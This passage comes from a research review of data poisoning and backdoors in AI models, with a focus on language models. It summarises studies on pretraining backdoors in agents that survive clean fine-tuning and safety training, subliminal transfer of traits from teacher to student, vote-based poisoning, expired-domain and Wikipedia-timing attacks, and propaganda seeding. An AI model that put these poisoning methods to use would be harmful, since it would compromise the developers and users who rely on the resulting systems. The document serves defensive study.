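The smallest dose was about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents, and it left only a trace of the backdoor. Each row is a single run, so the difference between the two lowest doses is probably noise. Hu and colleagues measured success after clean fine-tuning and alignment, which may have removed part of what the model learned in pretraining. They didn't vary the amount of clean text, so the number of poisoned documents fell along with their share, and the drop from 20% to about 1% doesn't show that dilution works.

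Their other results suggest that larger models are easier to poison. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path and the dose was 0.1%, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% for a model with 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, all trained on the same amount of text. Souly and colleagues stopped at 13 billion parameters, and nobody has published a comparable test on models the size of today's leading ones. If the trend continues to that size, those models will be even easier to poison.

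### Poison that clean text contradicts

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything is in the position of the spammer with "cheap", because all the clean text teaches the opposite. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether a fraction of the tokens was corrupted. They then compared the models' perplexity on clean text. The damage followed an approximate power law:

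relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a

C and a are constants for a given model at a given point in training. When poison is a small share of the data, doubling the clean data roughly halves that share. The damage then halves if a is 1 and falls by about 29% if a is 0.5. Halder and colleagues found that the exponent a changed with model size and training time, so more clean data reduce this kind of damage, but not at a single rate.

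A small image-classification study shows the same contrast. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) assigned random wrong labels to some training images of handwritten digits. A logistic regression classifier's accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points when 5% of the labels were wrong and by about 7 points at 20%. Backdoors succeeded on at least 96.7% of triggered images at every share of poisoned data they tried, though even the lowest share was 400 images.

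The effect of false statements may also depend on how many true ones contradict them. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of four models on statements about a small set of well-known facts, such as the capital of France, and made some of the statements false. When 10% were false, the models gave the planted answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55%. Every run was equally long, so the number of false statements rose with their share. The results are consistent with true statements counteracting false ones, but a direct test would keep the number of false statements fixed and add more true ones.

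Opinions about brands seem to lie somewhere in between. In Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the poison consisted of short exchanges that praised one company over a rival, for instance Boeing over Airbus. Clean web text mentions both companies constantly but presumably makes few such direct comparisons. The researchers trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter and measured how much more often each one preferred the favoured brand than a clean model did. Their figures make it possible to compare models that saw similar amounts of poison at very different shares:

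| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Larger model, a tenth of the share |
|---|---|---|
| about 270,000 | 65 million parameters, 0.01%: +9.5 points | 709 million, 0.001%: +11.1 points |
| about 560,000 | 150 million, 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001%: +11.2 |
| about 2.7 million | 65 million, 0.1%: +18.6 | 709 million, 0.01%: +17.6 |
| about 5.6 million | 150 million, 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01%: +18.7 |

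Three of the four pairs are close. But at a constant share of 0.001%, the effect grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which had seen 20 times as many poisoned tokens. The number of poisoned tokens therefore predicts the effect better than their share does. The second row suggests that share may still matter a little. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would hide some dilution.

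### Why clean text may not protect against a trigger

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation for why the poisoned share of the training data has only a weak effect on an attack's success. They compare a classifier that only adds up weighted inputs with one that can also learn a new feature, here a detector for the trigger. As the poisoned share shrinks, the attacker needs a stronger trigger, meaning a more conspicuous one, to stay equally successful. The required strength grows as share^(−1/2) in the first classifier but only as share^(−1/4) in the second. If the share falls to a hundredth of its original value, the trigger must be 10 times as strong in the first case but only about 3.2 times as strong in the second.

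This explains only part of the constant-number result. Between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models, the poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of about 22. Even the classifier that learns features would then need a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, but the researchers used the same trigger throughout. The theory also describes a single artificial neuron that sorts data into two classes, so its exponents may not apply to language models.

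Sometimes clean data even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and it never answered in German. But when they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the new copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that mentioned other names.

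Longer training wasn't the cause, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Clarke and colleagues think that the clean lists remove an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name always appear together, so the model can associate German with either. Clean lists show the task without German, which leaves the name. They express this in a simple formula for how much of the planted trait appears when a prompt contains the trigger:

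trait = 1 / [1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)]

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is the clean examples' similarity to the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, the result for 5,000 poisoned examples alone is 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples and the same matching clean data, the result is just 0.06, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

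The experiments agree with the formula on these points. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. Clean data did dilute the poison again when poisoned examples were so rare that an average training batch contained less than one. Clarke and colleagues tested fine-tuning on two small language models, plus a small image classifier, so nobody knows whether the effect occurs in pretraining. But it already undermines the natural precaution of training a model on a suspicious batch of data by itself to see whether anything goes wrong.

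### Limits on the attacker's share

The ceiling of v/(1 − v) remains correct for Kloft and Laskov's detector, but a developer can't rely on it to limit backdoors in a language model, because most clean text doesn't counteract the trigger. A percentage cap on how much any one contributor may supply is also unreliable, because it allows more documents as the corpus grows. A cap of 0.01% allows about 700 documents of the length used by Souly and colleagues in a corpus of 12 billion tokens, and about 15,500 in a corpus of 260 billion.

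A cap on the number of documents would avoid this problem, but the developer would have to know how many poisoned documents are harmless. That number was somewhere between 100 and 250 for the gibberish backdoor and may differ for other backdoors. The cap would also have to apply to the attacker's total across every name they post under.

Wang and Feizi's limit on time doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on when the attack began and not on dilution.

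## Does the new model inherit poison from the old one?

An operator can remove poison from a naive Bayes filter by deleting the planted messages and recounting the words in the rest. Training a large neural network from scratch is expensive, so developers often start from the old model's weights. They may also train the new model on labels or text that the old one produced. Each of these shortcuts could pass poison to the new model even if all the newly collected data are clean.

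### Clean training on top of poisoned weights

Fine-tuning and alignment both start from the weights that pretraining produced, so a backdoor in those weights could survive both. Hu and colleagues measured how well the backdoors in their small agents worked after each round of clean training. They first fine-tuned the agents on instructions and command-line tasks, then trained them on human preferences, and finally used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

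For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters and 0.1% of its pretraining data poisoned, the attack succeeded on these percentages of prompts:

| Trigger | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking file path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Each figure is an average over three runs and again allows the agent 32 attempts at each prompt. (The 20.0% for the rare string in the comparison of doses came from one of these three runs.)

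At first the backdoors hardly worked, because the models hadn't learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Fine-tuning on clean data taught them that format, which made the backdoors usable. The two later rounds changed little. Ordinary tests of the finished agents would not have revealed the backdoors, since the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks and never ran the attacker's command in a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks.

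Both rows of the table come from poisoned documents that *declare* a rule, stating as fact in ordinary prose what should happen when the trigger appears. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that *demonstrate* the behaviour in sample conversations. After reinforcement learning, the demonstrations worked on only 3.2% of prompts with the file path and on none with the rare string. The researchers suggest that the model learns a way of responding from a demonstration, which later clean conversations can overwrite, but learns something more like a belief from a declaration. In their account, the agent learns to use its tools in later training, but nothing there contradicts the belief, so the agent can still act on it. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

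The result extends a 2024 finding that Hu and colleagues cite. Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models, and clean safety training did not remove them. Commercial developers may use far more computation in the later rounds than Hu and colleagues did, so the same backdoors might fade more in a commercial model.

Some backdoors fade quickly. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) trained an image classifier on five tasks in a row, each with two new categories, and planted three well-known kinds of backdoor during the first task. All three failed after two or three more tasks. The classifier's weights had to change a lot to fit each new pair of categories, and those changes erased its response to the triggers. An agent's later training probably disturbs what it learned in pretraining much less.

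Guo and colleagues then designed backdoors to survive training on later tasks. In one test, they found that the neurons most important for the first task changed by only 0.05 on average during the next four tasks, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons. A backdoor tied to these stable neurons still worked on more than 90% of triggered images in most of their tests, and on 82% in the worst case. The attack worked equally well whether the training limited forgetting with a penalty on weight changes or with replay. But the attacker has to control the whole training process for one task, so planting data isn't enough. The main risk is therefore to developers who build on weights that a stranger has trained.

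### Relearning a backdoor that seemed to be gone

A backdoor that no longer works may still have left traces in the model's weights. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) treated backdoored image classifiers with five published purification methods, which fine-tune or prune a model using a small amount of clean data. Afterwards, the triggers almost never worked. The researchers then trained each purified model for five more epochs, or passes through the data, on 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned.

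The backdoor came back in every case. After two of the methods that had seemed most effective, its success rate recovered to roughly 82% and 85% on average. The attacker needed less than 1% of the poisoned images used to plant the backdoor. If the original attack had poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images, that would be fewer than 25 images. Models that had never had the backdoor did not learn it from the same treatment.

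When an operator keeps retraining the same model, an attacker who got a backdoor into last year's version may need only a little new poisoned data to revive it, even if the operator has since cleaned the model and checked that the trigger no longer works. If the operator instead trains from fresh weights, the attacker has to supply the full amount of poisoned data again.

Some of the backdoored models did resist the new poison about as well as clean ones. Min and colleagues had fine-tuned these models on images that contained the real trigger but had correct labels. Lowd and Meek had done much the same when they retrained their filters on disguised spam labelled as spam. In both cases, the new data contradicted what the attacker wanted the model to learn, which ordinary clean data don't do. Min and colleagues found that the correct labels also moved the weights much further from their backdoored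 state than the other methods did. Because this treatment requires the defender to know the trigger, they also proposed a method that uses a reconstructed trigger and pushes the weights further away in the same manner. This method kept attack success low in their tests.

Continued training can also let poison into a model with a clean history. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, trained a classifier on customers' purchase records, then continued its training on the same records plus a single poisoned one. In 34 of 73 cases, the added record made the model misclassify a record that the attacker had chosen. The attacker was unusually strong because it knew the model's weights and could try up to 100 candidate poisoned records against each target.

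A trained model already fits its clean data, so those examples hardly change it, while a poisoned example can still cause a large adjustment. When Hong and colleagues capped the adjustment from each example and added a little random noise, attacks using a single poisoned record succeeded in only 13 of 73 cases. The cap was less useful when attackers could add several poisoned records; they still succeeded in 45 of 73 cases.

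### Learning from a poisoned teacher

In *distillation*, a new model, called the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of an older one, called the teacher. Developers often use it to make a smaller, cheaper model. A spam filter that trains on its own verdicts does something similar. The student has its own weights, so it can inherit a backdoor only if the teacher's outputs on the student's training data reveal it.

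Many researchers had therefore regarded distillation on clean data as a way to remove backdoors. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They trained teachers with six kinds of backdoor and distilled each into a smaller student using only clean images. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

| Backdoor | Teacher | Student |
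|---|---|---|
| Small patch added to the image | 99.11% | 0.11% |
| Reflection added to the image | 97.73% | 0.80% |
| Slight warping of the image | 99.98% | 0.09% |
| Second pattern blended into the image | 99.89% | 0.10% |
| Common pattern in one corner | 99.95% | 96.23% |
| Common pattern of broad light and shade | 100% | 96.65% |

The first four triggers are artificial and never appear in clean photographs. To build the other two backdoors, Lee and colleagues looked for a visual pattern that many ordinary photographs already share, then relabelled 3–5% of the training images, choosing only ones with that pattern. For example, many photographs might have a similar dark corner, and the attacker could relabel them all as "goldfish". The student's clean photographs will also include many dark corners, and the teacher's output will lean towards "goldfish" for each of them. The student learns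 the connection, and the attacker can later add a dark corner to any image to trigger the backdoor.

Continued training and distillation affect a poisoned association differently, depending on whether the clean data contain the feature that the attacker used. If that feature is a made-up word, "zorvex", which never appears in the clean data, continued training leaves the association in place. A student model distilled on the same data starts from fresh weights and never sees the word, so it doesn't learn the association. Distillation is riskier when the feature is common, like the word "cheap". Correctly labelled examples contradict the association, but in distillation the poisoned teacher supplies the labels, so any clean example containing the word can pass the association on to the student.

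Real networks follow this contrast less neatly. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their larger teacher on 1% of the clean data, the patch and the warping stopped working, although both are artificial. The blended pattern still worked 99.9% of the time, and the pattern of light and shade still worked 99.8% of the time.

The natural-pattern backdoors also passed to students with quite different designs from the teacher's, with success rates between 84.6% and 96.2%. Success fell to zero when the distillation images included none from the attacker's target category, but the developer doesn't know which category that is and presumably wants the student to recognise all of them. A more practical precaution is to give the true labels more weight and the teacher's outputs less. In one student, this cut the corner pattern's success rate from 94.8% to 52.5%, but the pattern of light and shade still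 worked 94.8% of the time.

These attacks need more access than an attacker gets by planting a few web pages. Lee and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the teacher's training, and they tested only image models. The relabelling also reduced the teacher's accuracy on clean images by two to four percentage points, a drop that a careful developer might notice.

### Poison in data that the old model wrote

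A developer who asks the old model to write training examples for the new one can read them and delete anything suspicious, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that this may not be enough. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Cloud's team told a teacher model that it loved cats, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that wasn't just numbers in the right format and trained a student model on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about cats, but it was more likely to choose the cat when asked for its favourite animal. They named this *subliminal learning*. The German experiment by Clarke and colleagues, which also used number lists, builds on the same effect.

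A preference for cats is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that other researchers have passed backdoors from a teacher model to a student model in this way. Filtering the data by content can't stop it, because the data contain nothing about the trait.

The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, meaning that both come from the same pretrained weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests with three animals, in both directions, between two families of openly available models, Qwen and OLMo. A Qwen student named tigers in 8.4% of its answers before training and 2.6% after training on numbers generated by an OLMo teacher that favoured tigers. The largest increase in any of the tests was from 11.9% to 13.2%, so practically nothing passed between the families.

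A likely reason is that telling a model to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to its internal activity. The student learns a similar vector because this helps it imitate the numbers the teacher generates. The same vector would presumably have a different effect in a model from another family.

Successive versions of a product often share a base model, so this condition gives less protection in routine refits than it might seem. A developer who pretrains a new base model from fresh random weights should be safe from this effect, even if the old model wrote some of the data. But the new model could still learn any poison that is plainly visible in the text.

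Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on how the model is fine-tuned. The earlier experiments on open models had used *LoRA*, which saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. When they varied the size of the add-on, the trait passed on best at medium sizes. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. Cloud and colleagues had also found subliminal learning in OpenAI's models, but the company doesn't publish its fine-tuning procedure, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies there.

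The trait also depended on the instructions that came before the question. In one test, the teacher favoured wolves, and the student was trained with its standard opening instruction, which identifies it as Qwen. With that instruction, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. The figure fell to 12.9% with no instruction and 19.9% with one identifying it as ChatGPT. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to transmit behaviour. However, an attacker planting a backdoor also wants behaviour that appears only after certain words, and someone who tests the student with different instructions from those used in training could easily miss it.

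A tester may also test for the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave each teacher model one of 30 favourite colours, and the student models often became fonder of related colours as well as the teacher's own.

Developers have some defences against this transfer. Most of it happens at a few positions in the text, where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving these positions out of training mostly removes the effect, but finding them requires a clean model for comparison. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify the traits a student has picked up by examining its LoRA add-on, without access to the training data.

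### Unlearning or starting again

A developer who discovers poison in an existing model may hope to remove it without discarding the weights. *Machine unlearning* methods try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight of these methods under generous conditions. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They ran the tests on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model that they had fine-tuned on film reviews.

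None of the methods matched retraining without the poison across the attacks. The simplest, continued training on the clean part of the data, worked fairly well against indiscriminate poisoning. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images had cut the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Ten epochs of clean training raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained without the poison. But continued training usually failed against poison aimed at particular inputs, even though the model's general accuracy looked good.

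Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effects of poison can survive further training. Poisoned examples move a model's weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing their effect takes more training. They also move the weights in directions that clean examples barely affect, so further training on clean examples can't move them back. The researchers found evidence for both reasons in simple models that add up weighted features, but not in full neural networks. The second reason is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that backdoors faded only slowly under clean training.

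*The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that unlearned models can remain distinguishable from retrained ones even when all the data were clean. An attacker can also slow unlearning down with poison designed for that purpose, as *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed.

Retraining from scratch avoids these problems, but it repeats all of the original computation, which is at least ten times what Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed for unlearning. A spam filter needs little computation to retrain, but Souly and colleagues' largest model would need another pass through 260 billion tokens. A commercial developer would also have to repeat the fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, since all build on the discarded weights. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that even 10% of the training computation is a significant expense for a large model, so few developers would start again on suspicion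 alone.

### Retraining with some of the poison still in the data

Starting from fresh weights removes only what the old weights contained. If the poisoned examples are still in the training set, the new model learns from them too. A developer will rarely find them all.

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of the training images for several classifiers, then removed some of the manipulated images and retrained from scratch. Removing 80% of them did not get rid of the harm. In a training set of 50,000 images, that would leave 100 manipulated ones. Results from language models suggest the same problem. If an attacker has planted 1,250 documents and the developer finds 80% of them, the remaining 250 are as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor at every model size.

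When the developer has found only a small part of the poison, editing the old model can work better than retraining. Goel and colleagues tested a method called *selective synaptic dampening*, which reduces the weights that matter most for the known poisoned examples. It removed a backdoor triggered by a small patch of white pixels when the developer had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. All the poisoned images share the same trigger, so weights that respond to some of them probably respond to the rest.

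The method failed completely against a different attack, which swapped labels between two similar categories such as cats and dogs, and it also made the classifier less accurate overall. Schoepf and Foster (2024) later improved the method in *Potion*, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Pawelczyk and colleagues included dampening among the eight methods they tested, and it could not remove their subtler, targeted poison from an image classifier even with a complete list of the poisoned images. Dampening therefore seems useful mainly against simple triggers, when a developer has a sample of the poison but can't find the rest.

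Removing data can even set off an attack. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe "camouflaged" poisoning, in which the attacker plants some examples that would cause a particular error and others that hide their effect. The model behaves normally at first. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the camouflage, perhaps by invoking a right to have personal data removed, and the retrained model makes the error. A training window might remove the camouflage without any request, if the camouflage expires before the harmful examples do. Retraining from scratch doesn't prevent this attack, because the harmful examples are still in the data.

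## Can curation keep poison out of the retraining data?

Curation means selecting, filtering or verifying data before retraining on it. It keeps poison out only if the curator can recognise poison and the attacker can't influence what the curator accepts. A careful person can sort one mailbox by hand, but nobody reads all of the billions of web pages used to train a large AI model.

### How attackers reach web data

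Most early research on poisoning assumed that attackers could get their examples into a training set and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cheap ways to get such examples in.

*Split-view poisoning* exploits web content that changes after a dataset lists it. Publishers of large image collections often distribute only web addresses and captions, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each developer then downloads the images, perhaps years later. If a listed domain expires in the meantime, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address.

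At 2023 prices, an attacker could spend $60 on expired domains and control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of hundreds of millions of images. COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released, because its publishers had taken nearly a year to collect it and some domains had expired by then. To see whether anyone still downloaded such collections, Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains from ten of them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

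The researchers also tried the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) but keeping their captions. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image in the intended way 60% of the time. They searched two collections for signs of an earlier attack like this and found none.

In *frontrunning poisoning*, an attacker needs to control a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots, not the live site. When Carlini and colleagues studied the attack, Wikipedia copied its English articles twice a month in a fixed order, so an attacker could predict, usually to within about half an hour, when it would copy a given article. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if an editor later reverses it. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5%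 of English articles this way. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The estimates don't account for bans or limits on how fast one person can edit, so a real attacker would probably poison fewer articles.

The remedy for split-view poisoning is a *checksum*, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. Publishers of six of the ten collections added checksums after Carlini and colleagues contacted them, and a popular download tool can now verify them. But three large collections released later in 2023 had none. Verifying checksums also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original checksums.

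To counter frontrunning, Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or delay each snapshot and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. They estimated that a one-day delay would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report that it adopted either remedy.

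These precautions matter more to a developer who retrains often. Each time the developer downloads an old list again for a refit, attackers get another chance, and more of the list's domains will have expired. Keeping the first copy avoids this. But neither checksums nor saved copies help if a page was already poisoned when the developer first collected it.

### Campaigns to seed the web

The best-known suspected case is Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded in February 2025 that the network's main goal was probably to manipulate AI systems, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". In March, the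 misinformation tracker NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots it tested had repeated Pravda's narratives in 33% of their answers.

The Alliance attributes this to training data, but NewsGuard's own report, which Meduza (2025) quotes, refers to chatbots' "retrieved data". Many chatbots search the web while composing an answer, so a false page can affect the answer without entering a training set. This matters for retraining because an operator can stop a page from affecting answers through search by blocking the website, but a false claim that a model has learned stays in its weights.

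Most of the evidence points to poison entering through search rather than training. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours, which is far too soon for retraining, although the title refers to training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to data poisoning, but the successful example it gives, a false report that Donald Trump had died of rabies, appeared in a search engine's AI summary.

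How often chatbots repeat propaganda depends heavily on what they are asked. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes an April 2025 test in which researchers repeatedly put 13 questions to four chatbots from two countries. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all the Pravda citations came in answers to questions about obscure claims that reputable outlets hadn't covered. The researchers blame these "data voids" and see little sign of grooming. They also criticise NewsGuard for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation.

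The Global Disinformation Index (GDI)'s *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives a much higher figure. On contested topics with little mainstream coverage, two recent models repeated claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. GDI chose those topics because they were data voids, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. Propagandists can also exploit data voids by choosing subjects that nobody else has written about.

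The sources that AI assistants cite also vary by language. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, but only 4.0% of Latvian ones. The rate didn't rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

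Pravda's text has nevertheless reached Common Crawl, a free archive that developers use for training data and that adds roughly two billion pages in each monthly release. DFRLab's audit *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the archive held 37 pages from the main English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those pages are a tiny share of the archive, but their share may be a poor guide to their effect on a model. Graf and colleagues shifted small models' brand preferences with about 270,000 poisoned tokens, and 40,000 pages would exceed that at seven tokens each. However, Graf's poison repeated one message, while Pravda's articles cover many subjects, most of which other websites also discuss.

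Nobody has shown that a model learned from these pages. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, but Meta had stopped collecting its data in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. The researchers therefore looked for older propaganda by giving the model the opening of an article and checking whether it could continue the text:

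- It completed a January 2023 article about Ukrainian laboratories from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.
- It reproduced nothing from a Russian site called Reliable Russian News, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- It reproduced no articles from Glassbridge, a group of pro-China sites. These pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archive contained only empty pages. The model did know some press releases from the same network, which load without a script.

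The RT result shows that propaganda can get through a large developer's filters. Cases where a model failed to recite a text are harder to interpret, because the model may still have learned from it.

Some people now openly try to damage models. Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a project that offers web crawlers text, including faulty code, meant to spoil AI training. Its members reportedly work for large US AI companies. It is not known how much of this material is in training sets or whether it has affected any model.

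### Votes on a model's answers

A developer can refuse to train on unknown websites, but feedback from users necessarily comes from outsiders. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way to poison a model through this feedback, even though users can only approve or disapprove of what the model has written.

Suppose an attacker wants the model to believe in an invented African animal called a "wag". The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and state either that the wag is a real animal or that it isn't a recognised species, then votes for the answer only when it says the wag is real. Training on these votes makes the false answer more likely. The coin flip gets the model to produce that answer some of the time, so that the attacker has something to vote for and training has room to increase how often it appears.

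Hillel and colleagues trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of which came from the simulated attacker. They then tested it with multiple-choice questions, without the coin flip. The model chose the false statement about wags 51% of the time, up from 5% before training. It did so 65% of the time when the attacker had also added "What is a Wag?" to each prompt. The model's general test scores hardly changed, so a routine check would not have revealed the attack.

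As with backdoors, honest ratings gave little protection. For a false report about the stock market, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. The researchers suggest that honest ratings don't counteract the false claim because they concern other subjects.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. At the usual dose, it didn't bring up wags or the false market news on its own. Even 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000 produced false answers only 16% of the time. But 200 poisoned ratings made it write code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its solutions. The researchers think it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. Changing the training method also weakened the attack, cutting its success rate on multiple-choice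 questions to about 11%.

The paper describes the attacker as a single user, but a user who casts hundreds of votes on the same subject should be easy to notice. Bursztein's advice to cap each user's reports would limit this attack, unless the attacker has many accounts. Hillel and colleagues could not test whatever safeguards commercial developers use.

Poisoned ratings can also corrupt the model that selects the training data. Developers often use a *reward model*, which predicts people's preferences, to choose the best of several answers for the language model to learn from. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) describes attacks that planted preferences for answers mentioning a chosen name, such as a brand, favourably or unfavourably. When the attacks promoted favourable mentions, the language model in many cases produced them in response to at least 95% of test prompts after three rounds of learning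 from the reward model's choices. The attackers had more power than an ordinary user because they could write the rated answers themselves.

### Removing outliers

If the source can't be trusted, the curator has to examine the data. A common method is to discard examples that look unusual, on the theory that poison must differ from clean data to change the model. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters, each of which discarded the most unusual 5% of the examples in each category. One filter measured an example's distance from the average of its category, and another measured its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour.

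Existing attacks failed against these filters. Koh and colleagues then designed attacks that accounted for the filters. Adding 3% poisoned data, or about 124 messages to a training set of 4,137, raised the error rate of an Enron spam filter from 3% to 24%.

Their attacks place poisoned examples close together to defeat filters that measure an example's distance from its neighbours. If six poisoned messages are nearly identical, each has five close neighbours and looks normal, however different it is from real mail. This doesn't fool a filter that measures distance from the average, because a few messages can't move the average far. To get past those filters, the attacker also searches for the most harmful examples that fall within the cutoff.

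An attacker loses little by clustering the poisoned examples together. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common kinds of classifier and a fixed filter that meets certain conditions, copies of just two poisoned examples, one in each category, can achieve any result that many different ones can. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can vary the copies slightly.

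The simulated attacker knew the clean training data, the training method and the test messages. A real spammer would know less and probably do less damage. The filters also ran automatically, and a person might have noticed that the poisoned messages weren't proper sentences. But the experiment shows that a filter's success against old attacks is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who knows how it works.

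### Comparing data with a few verified examples

An outlier filter relies on an assumption about what poison looks like. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, instead start with a few examples that an expert has already identified as poisoned or clean. In their main test, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the expert had verified 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten categories and two poisoned ones.

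SAGE uses a neural network, trained on a separate collection, to measure the similarity between images. It then scores each unverified image:

score = total weight of the verified poisoned images / total weight of all verified images

The weight of a verified image is e^(τ × similarity), so a larger τ gives the closest matches more influence. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the 20 clean examples. If its similarity to both poisoned examples is 0.8, it scores 0.83 and SAGE removes it. If that similarity is 0.6, it scores 0.27 and stays.

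Han and colleagues tested attacks in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels and look normal to a person. Some were meant to get a single image misclassified, and others planted backdoors.

| Data and attack | Poisoned images found | Attack success without SAGE | Attack success with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
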